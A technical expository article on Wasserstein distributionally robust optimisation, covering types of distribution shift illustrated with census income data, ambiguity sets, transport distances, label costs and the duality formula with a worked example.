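# Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation and worst-case distribution shift

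## Distribution shift and the idea of optimising for the worst case

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation (Wasserstein DRO) is a method for training a predictive model, or for choosing a decision under uncertainty, when future data may not look like past data. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on a sample. Wasserstein DRO instead minimises the model's largest average error over all probability distributions within a fixed distance of that sample. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The method was developed in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to order, and is now also used in statistics and machine learning. Much of its appeal comes from the problem of distribution shift, since the data a model is used on often differ statistically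 from its training data, which makes it less accurate.

### Expected loss and ordinary training

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced an income prediction task built from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Each record describes one working person through ten features, such as age, education, occupation and hours worked, and the model predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000. The records cover all fifty states and Puerto Rico, so a researcher can train a model in one place and test it in another.

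Write $z=(x,y)$ for a record, with $x$ the features and $y$ the outcome, and $\theta$ for the parameters of the model. The loss $\ell(\theta,z)$ is a number for how badly the model does on that record; the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss under a distribution $P$ is the average over people drawn at random from $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta,Z)],$$

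which for the 0/1 loss is the share of people the model gets wrong. Nobody knows $P$, only a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from it. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), therefore minimises the average loss on the sample:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i).$$

This treats the sample, with weight $1/n$ on each record, as if it were the whole population. That is reasonable if $n is large relative to the model's complexity and future records come from the same $P$. The second condition tends to fail. The training data come from the source distribution and the deployment data from the target distribution, which does not appear in the formula.

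In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained an income classifier on 20,000 Californian records. Its accuracy was 81.4% in California and 71.8% in Puerto Rico. But when Ding and colleagues trained on one state and tested on another, accuracy could rise as well as fall.

### What can change between source and target

A joint distribution of features and outcomes factors into two pieces, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, and either can change. The first, $p(x)$, is how common each kind of person is, and the second, $p(y\mid x)$, is how likely a person of that kind is to earn more than $50,000.

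Covariate shift (X-shift) changes $p(x)$ and leaves $p(y\mid x)$ alone. Liu and colleagues constructed an example from California data, splitting people at age 25, drawing 80% of the training data from the younger group and reversing the proportions in the test data. Accuracy fell by about eleven percentage points. Their decomposition of the loss, which compares the two populations on inputs that both contain, attributed essentially all of the drop to the change in inputs. The experiment is also an example of subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups change but the distribution within each group stays the same. It fits both definitions because age is one of the features, so changing the share of young people does not change $p(y\mid x)$.

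Conditional shift (Y|X-shift) changes $p(y\mid x)$ itself, so two people with identical records have different prospects in the two places. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, the same decomposition attributed 89% of the loss to conditional shift. The differences were largest among college-educated people in business, financial, legal and educational jobs. This suggested language as a cause, because such work depends on communication, most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, and the income task has no column for English proficiency. Adding English proficiency from the census survey as a feature reduced the drop from about ten points to about two. The same feature did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota.

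Conditional shift can come from a variable missing from the model, as that repair illustrates. If people with the same record and the same level of English have roughly similar prospects in both places, then the change was largely in the mix of English speakers, which is a subpopulation shift in the missing variable. A change in group proportions doesn't alter $p(y\mid x)$ if the features reveal the group, but it can look like a change in how the labour market works if they don't.

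Label shift uses the opposite factorisation, $p(x,y)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The share of high earners changes, but the profiles of high earners and low earners stay the same. Suppose a record is twice as common among high earners as among low earners. If half the population earns above the threshold, Bayes' rule gives a person with that record a two-in-three chance of being a high earner. If only a fifth does, the chance is one in three, so the best prediction changes from high earner to low earner. Label shift therefore usually changes $p(y\mid x)$ as well, but knowing the new share of high earners is enough to correct for this.

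Real shifts mix these types. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compared covariate and label shift on census data. It found that differences between states look more like covariate shift and changes over time within a state look more like label shift, though neither description fits exactly. That comparison does not rule out conditional shift between states. Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of the 169 source–target pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points. An August 2025 revision of their study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), widened the testbed to eight datasets and again found conditional shift to be the most common type. These datasets are all tables of economic, traffic and similar records, where missing variables are the norm. Liu and colleagues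 expect conditional shift to be rarer in image recognition, where the pixels mostly determine what the picture shows.

### The min-max problem

Someone who cannot name the target distribution may still be able to name a set that contains it. Distributionally robust optimisation starts from such a set, the ambiguity set $\mathcal{P}$, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

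The formula reads from the inside out. For each model $\theta$, the supremum ("sup") is the maximum expected loss over all distributions $Q$ in the set, or the value approached if no distribution attains a maximum. The chosen model is the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Because the modeller chooses first and an imaginary adversary then picks the distribution knowing the model, different models generally face different worst cases.

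The expected loss in deployment cannot exceed the value of the min-max problem if the target distribution lies in $\mathcal{P}$. This argument gives no bound for targets outside $\mathcal{P}$.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) places the problem between two older ones. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only one distribution, the supremum disappears and the problem becomes stochastic programming, which minimises expected cost under a distribution taken as correct. Ordinary training is the case where that distribution is the empirical distribution of the sample. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on the allowed outcomes, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst outcome, and the problem becomes robust optimisation, which does not use probabilities.

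For prediction, the second extreme is close to useless. If any combination of features and income is allowed, every classifier gets some possible person wrong. Every classifier then has a worst-case loss of 1, so the criterion can't be used to choose between them. The method therefore depends on choosing a set of intermediate size and sensible shape.

To motivate optimising for the worst case rather than, say, an average over plausible distributions, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to the Ellsberg paradox. Many people prefer to bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls over one with an unknown mix, even when the unknown urn offers equal or better odds. The worst-case criterion matches this common attitude, but whether the attitude is wise depends on how harmful the bad cases are.

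### From the newsvendor to transport distances

Herbert Scarf posed the first problem of this type in 1958. A newsvendor buys papers in the morning at cost $c$, sells them at price $p$, and throws the leftovers away. Scarf supposed that the vendor knows the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand and nothing else, and asked for the order with the best worst-case expected profit. As Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out, the answer has a closed form. With $\eta = 1-c/p$, the profit margin as a share of the price, the vendor should order

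$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}$$

if $\eta$ exceeds $\sigma^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$, and nothing if $\eta$ falls short of it. The table applies this to a mean and a standard deviation of 50, next to the best order for a vendor who knows that demand follows an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Margin $\eta$ | Best order, exponential demand | Scarf's order |
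|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 115 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 296 |

The zero in the first row is worth working through. One distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50 is a coin toss between no customers and 100 customers. At a margin of 0.40 each paper costs 60% of its price and, under the coin toss, sells half the time, so every paper ordered loses money on average. At a margin of 0.90 the worst case is different: against an order of 117, it is a demand of 33 with probability 0.9 and of 200 with probability 0.1. (Robust optimisation, if zero demand is possible at all, would have the vendor order nothing at any margin.)

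Critics have found these two-point demands too artificial to plan for. Das and colleagues reply that the order is what matters, and that Scarf's order is also optimal for a particular smooth, heavy-tailed demand distribution. The rule is therefore less odd than its worst cases suggest, but the table shows how much it can cost when demand is well behaved.

Later researchers generalised this approach while still using moments. Delage and Ye, whose 2010 paper gave the field its name, let the mean and covariance vary within bounds around their estimates, and often obtained problems that standard software can solve. But very different distributions can share the same moments, as the coin toss and the exponential do. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that even with tight bounds and a huge sample, a moment-based set still contains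 distributions far from the true one.

The next step was to define the set as a neighbourhood of a nominal distribution, usually the sample itself, with a radius that the modeller can tune. Divergence-based sets measure closeness by ratios of probabilities. The best-known example uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the adversary gives record $i$ the weight $q_i$ in place of $1/n$, the divergence is $\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$, which must not exceed the radius. Such sets suit subpopulation shift well. To turn the young Californian sample into the old one, the adversary multiplies the weight of each older person by four and divides the weight of each younger person by four. But the adversary can only re-weight existing records, so a kind of person absent from the sample is absent from every distribution in the set. This is a serious defect for continuous data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015),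 in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any finite list of points, so a Kullback–Leibler ball around a sample contains the true distribution with probability zero.

Transport-based sets remove this restriction by letting the adversary move the data points, with a limit on the average distance they move. A Wasserstein ball around a finite sample contains continuous distributions as well as discrete ones. The inner problem was hard to solve because it ranges over infinitely many distributions on infinitely many points, and earlier methods relied on slow searches that were not guaranteed to find the worst distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that for many useful losses the problem reduces to a finite convex program. Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, also developed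 the theory for continuous data, and Wasserstein DRO in its present form dates from these papers.

### Sampling error and real change

People bring two different worries to the min-max problem, and the literature does not always say which one it is addressing.

A policy chosen on past data can disappoint because the sample is small. Suppose a hundred stocking policies all have the same true expected cost. Their average costs over a month of data will scatter around that value, and the policy with the lowest average will be lowest by chance. Its later costs will tend to be higher than that average, even though the demand distribution has not changed. Operations researchers call this the optimiser's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting. A robust formulation helps by penalising policies that look good only on the exact sample. The ambiguity set has to cover only the gap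 between the sample and the distribution it came from, so its radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate.

The other worry is that the target distribution really differs from the source. Collecting ten times as many Californian records would not change the distance between the Californian and Puerto Rican distributions. A radius meant to cover that distance has to stay roughly as large as the shift, however big the sample.

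Corrupted training data call for nearly the opposite treatment from distribution shift. Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of events. A shift happens after the modeller has committed to a decision, so it makes sense to plan for the worst case. Corruption happens before, so the statistician can try to undo it, and classical robust statistics does this by looking for the *most* favourable distribution among plausible clean versions of the data. A min-max formulation centred on a corrupted sample guards against shifts around the wrong distribution. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, therefore use one method to clean the training data and a Wasserstein ball to handle the later shift.

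Most of the theory of Wasserstein DRO addresses overfitting. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing performance bounds need a radius that vanishes as the sample grows, so they reveal little about shifts that persist however large the sample is. More source data cannot settle how large the radius should be for such shifts. A small radius may leave the target distribution outside the ball, while a large one reduces accuracy by guarding against shifts that never occur.

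## The Wasserstein ball: which distributions it contains

Whether a target distribution lies within a given radius depends on the ground cost $c(z,z')$, which the modeller chooses. This is the cost of moving one unit of probability from the point $z$ to the point $z'$. Apart from a technical continuity condition, Kuhn and colleagues require only that $c$ is never negative and that $c(z,z)=0$. The ground cost can be infinite, which rules the move out, and $c(z,z')$ need not equal $c(z',z)$. In most applications, it is a distance between the two points or a power of that distance.

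### Couplings and the cheapest plan

A coupling is a plan for turning one distribution into another. When both distributions sit on finitely many points, the plan is a table whose entry $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of probability moved from point $i$ of the first distribution to point $j$ of the second. Row $i$ must sum to the probability of point $i$ under the first distribution, and column $j$ to the probability of point $j$ under the second. The total cost of the plan is $\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c(z_i,z'_j)$. For continuous distributions, the table becomes a joint distribution of a pair $(Z,Z')$, where $Z$ follows the first distribution and $Z'$ the second.

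Suppose the newsvendor's demand was 20 papers on half of last year's days and 80 on the other half, and this year it is 25 and 85. One coupling sends 20 to 25 and 80 to 85, so the average move is 5 papers. Another sends 20 to 85 and 80 to 25, for an average move of 60. The distance between two distributions should not depend on which coupling we happen to choose, so the definition uses one with the smallest average move. For single numbers like these, the coupling that keeps everything in order, smallest to smallest and largest to largest, is always among the best. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) describes this as turning one pile of dirt into another with the least work, and traces the idea to Gaspard Monge in 1781 and its modern formulation to Leonid Kantorovich in 1942.

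Let $d$ be a distance between data points. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ between distributions $Q$ and $P$ is

$$W_p(Q,P)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where the minimum runs over all couplings $\gamma$ of $Q$ and $P$. The ground cost here is $d^p$, and the final root brings the answer back to the units of $d$. At order 1, the formula gives the average distance that probability travels under the best plan. At order 2, it gives the root-mean-square distance. Order infinity is the limit as $p$ grows, and there the distance is the longest move in the plan, however little probability makes that move.

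The Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the nominal distribution $\hat P$ is the set of all $Q$ with $W_p(Q,\hat P)\le r$. When $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution of a sample, the adversary can shift the data points, merge them, move weight between them, or spread them out, in any combination that keeps the resulting distribution within $r$ of $\hat P$. For example, replacing each point on a line by a uniform spread reaching 0.2 to either side gives a distribution at most 0.1 away at order 1, since the average move is 0.1. The modeller can also restrict the ball to distributions over possible data values. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) gives the examples of pixel intensities, which have a known range, and blood glucose, which cannot be negative.

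### What each order lets an adversary do

The order of the Wasserstein distance determines how heavily one long move counts relative to several short ones. Suppose a distribution has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 1 and half at 2. One plan moves all the probability by one unit. Another leaves the probability at 1 in place and moves the probability at 0 by two units. The average distance moved is 1 under both plans, so they tie at order 1. At order 2, the first plan gives a distance of 1 and the second about 1.41. At order infinity, the distances are 1 and 2.

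This matters a great deal for what fits inside a ball. If all the nominal probability sits at one point and the adversary moves a share $m$ of it by a distance $D$, then $W_p=m^{1/p}D$. With a radius of 1, the longest possible move is therefore $m^{-1/p}$:

| Share of probability that moves | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
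| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

An order-1 adversary can thus concentrate its budget on rare, drastic changes. In a sample of 20,000 records, each record has a weight of 1/20,000, so a radius of 0.1 lets the adversary move one whole record by 2,000 units. For linear regression with a loss of bounded slope and no limits on the data values, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that an adversary can get arbitrarily close to the worst-case loss by moving an ever smaller piece of a single record ever further. If the inputs are ages, such a distribution includes impossible values, and restricting the ball to possible data excludes it.

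The distance $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, so for a given centre and radius $r$, a ball of higher order lies inside one of lower order. Balls of every order limit the change in the mean to $r$, but they differ in how they limit the spread. In one dimension, the standard deviation can change by at most $r$ within an order-2 ball, which follows from a lower bound on $W_2$ that Kuhn and colleagues present. An order-1 ball of any positive radius contains distributions with infinite variance, unless the modeller restricts the range of the data.

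Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, see a dilemma in choosing the order for applications such as finance. Order 1 admits distributions so dispersed that they hardly resemble the data. Higher orders stay closer to the data, but order 2 and above exclude every distribution with infinite variance, which an investor may not want to dismiss. Li and Mao propose summarising the lengths of the moves by something other than their mean or maximum, such as conditional value-at-risk, which here would be the average length of, say, the longest 5% of moves. A radius of 1 then excludes a general shift of more than 1 unit, as it does at order infinity, but still allows 1% of the probability to move 5 units, or 0.01% to move 500.

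A distribution lies in the order-infinity ball only if the probability it gives each region is no larger than the nominal probability within distance $r$ of that region. If the data form two clusters separated by a gap wider than $r$, no probability can cross the gap, so every distribution in the ball has the same proportions of the two clusters as the sample. Order infinity is therefore a natural choice for small measurement errors, or for changes to an image too slight for people to notice, but it does not protect against a subpopulation shift between well-separated groups.

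### Charging for changes of label

For classification, each data point has an input $x$ and a label $y$, and the ground cost has to put a price on changing either. The usual choice is

$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\lVert x-x'\rVert+\kappa\,\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\}.$$

The first term is the distance between the inputs, and the second adds the label cost $\kappa$ if the label changes. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this cost. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel, 2026) applies it to diagnosing faults in industrial machines, where sensor readings are noisy and different sites label faults inconsistently.

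The label cost works as an exchange rate: changing one label costs as much as moving one input by a distance $\kappa$. It also gives a simple limit on label changes. Let $s$ be the share of probability that changes label under the cheapest plan. Each unit of it costs at least $\kappa$, so at order 1 the total cost is at least $\kappa s$. The total cannot exceed $r$, and therefore

$$s\le \frac{r}{\kappa}.$$

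With $r=0.05$ and $\kappa=1$, the adversary can flip at most 5% of the labels, and it can reach that limit only if it leaves every input unchanged. For order 2, the limit is $(r/\kappa)^2$, which is 0.25% for the same numbers. At order infinity, the adversary can flip no labels when $r$ is below $\kappa$, and all of them otherwise.

The same bound gives a minimum distance for label shift. If the share of high earners falls from 50% to 20%, at least 30% of the probability must change label, so the order-1 distance is at least $0.3\kappa$.

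Many applications set $\kappa$ to infinity, which forbids label flips. Every distribution in the ball then has exactly the same label proportions as the sample, however large the radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues object that this assumes the labels contain no errors, which they consider untenable in most applications. They find the assumption even stranger for regression, because it rules out any outcome that does not appear in the training data.

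An infinite $\kappa$ does not, however, preserve the relation between input and outcome. Suppose a test score is the only feature, half the people score 0 and are all low earners, and the other half score 0.2 and are all high earners. Moving every low earner to 0.2 and every high earner to 0 changes no one's label. The distribution of scores and the share of high earners also stay the same, but the move completely reverses the relation between score and earnings. This pure conditional shift has a transport cost of only 0.2, because each person moves 0.2 and keeps their label.

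In 2025 lecture notes, Hongseok Namkoong describes regression with an infinite label cost as regression under covariate shift. The name makes sense if it means that only inputs move, but it is misleading in the stricter sense, where $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The ball contains conditional shifts, such as the reversal above, and leaves out many covariate shifts. For example, if the share of people scoring 0.2 rises from 50% to 60% and all of them are still high earners, $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed. But the share of high earners has risen to 60%, and with an infinite $\kappa$ no radius is large enough to include that shift.

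### Moved points and changed proportions

The main alternative to a Wasserstein ball is a set based on a divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which for distributions on finitely many points have the form

$$D_f(Q\Vert P)=\sum_i p_i\,f\!\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Taking $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Taking $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the χ² divergence, and $f(t)=\tfrac12|t-1|$ gives total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. How far apart the points are has no effect on a divergence, and two simple shifts show what follows from that.

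Suppose first that a recalibrated sensor adds 0.1 to every reading. Moving each point by 0.1 turns the old sample into the new one, and no plan can have a smaller average move, because the mean itself rises by 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore exactly 0.1 at every order. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new sample from the old one is infinite if any new reading falls on a value absent from the old sample, because the divergence divides the new probability of that value by its old probability, which is zero.

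The divergence is infinite partly because the nominal distribution is the raw sample. If a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 shifts by 0.1, its divergence from the original is only 0.005. A modeller who first fits a smooth distribution to the data can therefore use a divergence set to protect against small movements, but must then rely on that fit.

Now suppose that the data consist of two groups, each concentrated at a single point, and that the points are 10 units apart. In the source 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to the other, and in the target the split is 50/50. To get from one to the other, 40% of the probability has to travel 10 units, so the order-1 distance is $0.4\times10=4$. The divergence of target from source is

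$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51.$$

If the groups were 1,000 units apart, the order-1 distance would be 400 and the divergence would still be 0.51.

| Shift | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | $W_\infty$ | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves 0.1 (no new value matches an old one) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | infinite | 1 |
| Two groups, 10 units apart, go from 90/10 to 50/50 | 4 | 6.3 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.4 |

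The columns have different units, so 4 and 0.51 can't be compared directly. The sets can instead be compared by what else they contain once they are large enough to include the target. For the two groups, a Kullback–Leibler ball just large enough to include the 50/50 split contains only the mixtures in which the minority makes up between 0 and 50% of the population. An order-1 Wasserstein ball needs a radius of 4 to include the same split, and it then also includes the distribution in which every person moves 4 units towards the other group, which closes most of the gap between them. A modeller who expected only the proportions to change would therefore also be guarding against many other shifts. The Wasserstein ball is better suited to the recalibrated sensor, because an order-1 ball of radius 0.1 includes the target, while no Kullback–Leibler ball of finite radius around the sample does.

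Total variation belongs to both families. Kuhn and colleagues prove that it is also a transport distance, which differs from a Wasserstein distance only in its ground cost of 1 for every move, regardless of length. Within a total variation ball of radius 0.05, an adversary can move any 5% of the probability anywhere. The sensor's tiny error moves every point, so it counts as a shift of 1, the largest possible.

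Moment sets differ again in which distributions they contain. Scarf's set contains both exponential demand and the coin toss, although their order-1 distance is about 29 papers, more than half the mean. But if each day's exponential demand rises by a tenth of a paper, the new distribution falls outside Scarf's set because its mean is no longer exactly 50. Delage and Ye's bounds on the moments would allow the new distribution, but they would also allow the coin toss.

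### The ground cost as an assumption about change

These sets are based on different measures of how small a shift is, so none is simply larger or more cautious than the others. Choosing a Wasserstein ball means assuming that the likely changes have a low ground cost, and this assumption can fail for mundane reasons. For example, recording age in months instead of years multiplies the ground cost of a given change in age by twelve. A ball of the same radius then contains different distributions, although the people in the data are the same.

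Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but it also assumes that a change of one standard deviation in age is as plausible as the same change in hours worked. Categorical features also need a choice of distance. If a census file records occupation as a number, the difference between two codes is a poor measure of how similar the jobs are, so it is usually more sensible to assign the same distance to every change of occupation. However, this treats accountants as no closer to auditors than to roofers.

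The source data alone cannot determine these costs or the radius. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of California with Puerto Rico, the relationship between income and features changed most among graduates in fields such as law and finance. Under the standard label cost, changing a lawyer's income label costs the same $\kappa$ as changing a cook's, so a radius large enough to cover the change among lawyers also allows an equally large one among cooks. Modellers who know more about the likely shift can weight the features unequally or learn the ground cost from data. A uniform cost fits especially poorly when one correlation changes and the others stay the same.

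## Duality: from a worst distribution to a worst move for each data point

Once a modeller has chosen the ground cost, the order and the radius, training still requires computing the worst expected loss over the ball for every candidate model. Even checking whether a distribution belongs to the ball can be hard. Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2019 tutorial that computing the Wasserstein distance between a uniform distribution on a high-dimensional cube and a distribution on just two points is intractable. Duality avoids this difficulty by replacing the search over distributions with a search over a single number, λ, and a search for the most damaging place to move each data point.

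### Deriving the formula

For a fixed model, $\ell(z)$ is the loss on the record $z$. The ground cost is $c=d^p$, and the transport budget is $b=r^p$. A distribution $Q$ lies in the ball exactly when some coupling of the sample with $Q$ has an average cost of at most $b$.

Any such coupling takes probability $1/n$ from each data point $z_i$ and sends it somewhere. Let $Q_i$ be the distribution of destinations for the probability that starts at $z_i$. It may put everything on one destination or spread it over many. The resulting $Q$ is the average of the $Q_i$, so choosing a distribution in the ball amounts to choosing $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$:

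$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z')]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,Z')]\le b.$$

The shared budget is the only link between the data points. To remove it, replace the limit on transport with a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit. Take any plan that keeps within the budget. The unspent part of the budget is not negative, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount cannot lower the expected loss:

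$$\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z')]\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z')]+\lambda\Big(b-\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i,Z')]\Big).$$

Collecting the terms for each data point turns the right-hand side into

$$\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(Z')-\lambda c(z_i,Z')\big].$$

Each expectation here is an average over destinations, and an average cannot exceed the supremum of the quantity averaged. The expected loss of the plan is therefore at most

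$$\lambda b+\frac1n\sum_i\sup_{\zeta}\big\{\ell(\zeta)-\lambda c(z_i,\zeta)\big\},$$

where $\zeta$ ranges over all possible data values. The distributions $Q_i$ have dropped out. Since the inequality holds for every plan within the budget and every $\lambda\ge0$, the worst expected loss is at most the smallest value of this expression over $\lambda$. This is weak duality. It requires almost nothing of the loss, only that the expectations make sense.

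Strong duality is the harder result that the two sides are equal:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda r^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_\zeta\big\{\ell(\zeta)-\lambda c(z_i,\zeta)\big\}\Big\}.$$

If the nominal distribution is not a sample, its expectation replaces the average over data points. Weak duality is already useful in practice because every λ gives a valid upper bound on the model's expected loss under any distribution in the ball, though a badly chosen λ makes the bound loose.

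### A worked example

Suppose the data points are −1 and 1, the loss is $z^2$, the order is 2 and the radius is 0.5. The budget is then $0.5^2=0.25$, and the average loss on the sample is 1.

For the data point at 1, the inner problem is to maximise $\zeta^2-\lambda(\zeta-1)^2$. If λ is 1 or less, this expression has no upper limit, so the resulting bound is infinite. If λ is greater than 1, the expression is a downward-opening parabola with its peak at $\zeta=\lambda/(\lambda-1)$, and the height of the peak is also $\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. By symmetry, the point at −1 has a peak of the same height at $-\lambda/(\lambda-1)$. The dual problem is therefore

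$$\min_{\lambda>1}\;\frac{\lambda}{4}+\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}.$$

The derivative, $\tfrac14-\tfrac{1}{(\lambda-1)^2}$, is zero at $\lambda=3$, and the minimum is $0.75+1.5=2.25$.

The other side of the formula also gives 2.25. At $\lambda=3$ the best destinations are −1.5 and 1.5. Each point moves 0.5, so the average squared distance is 0.25, which is exactly the budget, and the average loss after the move is $1.5^2=2.25$. By weak duality, no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above 2.25, so this one is a worst case. Using the whole budget to move 1 to about 1.71, while leaving −1 in place, gives an expected loss of only 1.96.

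| λ | Best destination for the point at 1 | Average cost of the best moves | Upper bound on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 3.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.0625 | 2.5 |

### The multiplier as a price

The table shows why λ can be thought of as a price on transport. When λ is low, the adversary's best moves use more transport than the budget allows, and when it is high, they leave part of the budget unused. At λ = 3, they use exactly the budget of 0.25 units.

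The optimal λ is also the rate at which the worst expected loss rises with the budget. In the example, a budget of $b$ gives a worst expected loss of $(1+\sqrt b)^2$, whose slope at $b=0.25$ is 3. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.26 therefore raises the worst expected loss by about 0.03, from 2.25 to 2.28. The slope falls as the budget grows, reaching 2 at a budget of 1. A modeller who is unsure of the radius can use λ to estimate how much a slightly larger one would raise the worst expected loss.

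*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) shows that if the optimal λ is positive, any worst-case plan uses the entire budget. If the optimal λ is zero and a worst-case plan exists, the budget is large enough to move all the probability to where the loss is highest, so a larger budget would not increase the expected loss.

Under order 1, flipping a label incurs a penalty of λκ, where κ is the label cost, so the adversary gains only if the flip raises the loss by more than λκ. If κ is infinite, the search over ζ covers only inputs paired with the original label.

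### Why the two sides agree

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the shortest proof of strong duality. The proof treats the worst expected loss as a function $L(b)$ of the budget $b$. This function never decreases, since a larger budget allows more distributions. It is also concave. An equal mixture of a distribution within budget $b_1$ and another within budget $b_2$ uses at most the average of the two budgets. Its expected loss is the average of their expected losses, so $L$ at the average budget is at least the average of $L(b_1)$ and $L(b_2)$.

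If a concave function is finite, then through each point of its graph at a positive budget there passes a straight line that lies on or above the whole graph. The lowest line of slope λ that stays above the graph meets the vertical axis at height

$$\sup_{b\ge0}\{L(b)-\lambda b\}.$$

This height is the largest possible value of expected loss minus λ times transport cost when the budget is unlimited. The adversary can then treat each data point separately, so the height equals the average of the suprema in the dual formula. Choosing the slope whose line is lowest at $b$ gives $L(b)$.

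For a finite sample, the adversary can simply pick a best or nearly best destination for each point separately. A continuous nominal distribution has uncountably many starting points, and the chosen destinations must form a plan to which probabilities can be assigned. Zhang and colleagues call the condition that guarantees this the interchangeability principle. They prove that the dual formula holds at every positive budget if and only if the principle holds for every positive λ.

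Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove duality for order 1, with a sample of points in a convex set and a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Blanchet and Murthy allow any nominal distribution on a very broad class of spaces, as does the independent work of Gao and Kleywegt (2016), *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Both papers assume that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that where it jumps it takes the higher value. A 0/1 loss satisfies this if it counts points on the decision boundary as errors.

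| Proof | Ground cost | Loss | Nominal distribution | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | a norm | largest of finitely many concave functions | a sample | duality for moment problems |
| Blanchet and Murthy | any lower semicontinuous cost | upper semicontinuous | any | approximation by compact sets |
| Gao and Kleywegt | a power of a distance | upper semicontinuous | any | construction of nearly worst distributions |
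| Zhang and colleagues | any measurable cost | any measurable loss | any, given interchangeability | concavity in the budget |

Most of this generality matters little for a predictive model trained on a table of records, but it matters more in Blanchet and Murthy's applications, where one data point may be the entire path of an insurer's reserves over time. They doubted that the version of Gao and Kleywegt's proof they had seen covered such spaces. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues explicitly allows infinite costs, so it covers an infinite label cost. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) extends the formula to several transport budgets, each with its own multiplier. A modeller could use this to limit changes to inputs and labels separately, instead of weighting them against each other in a single budget.

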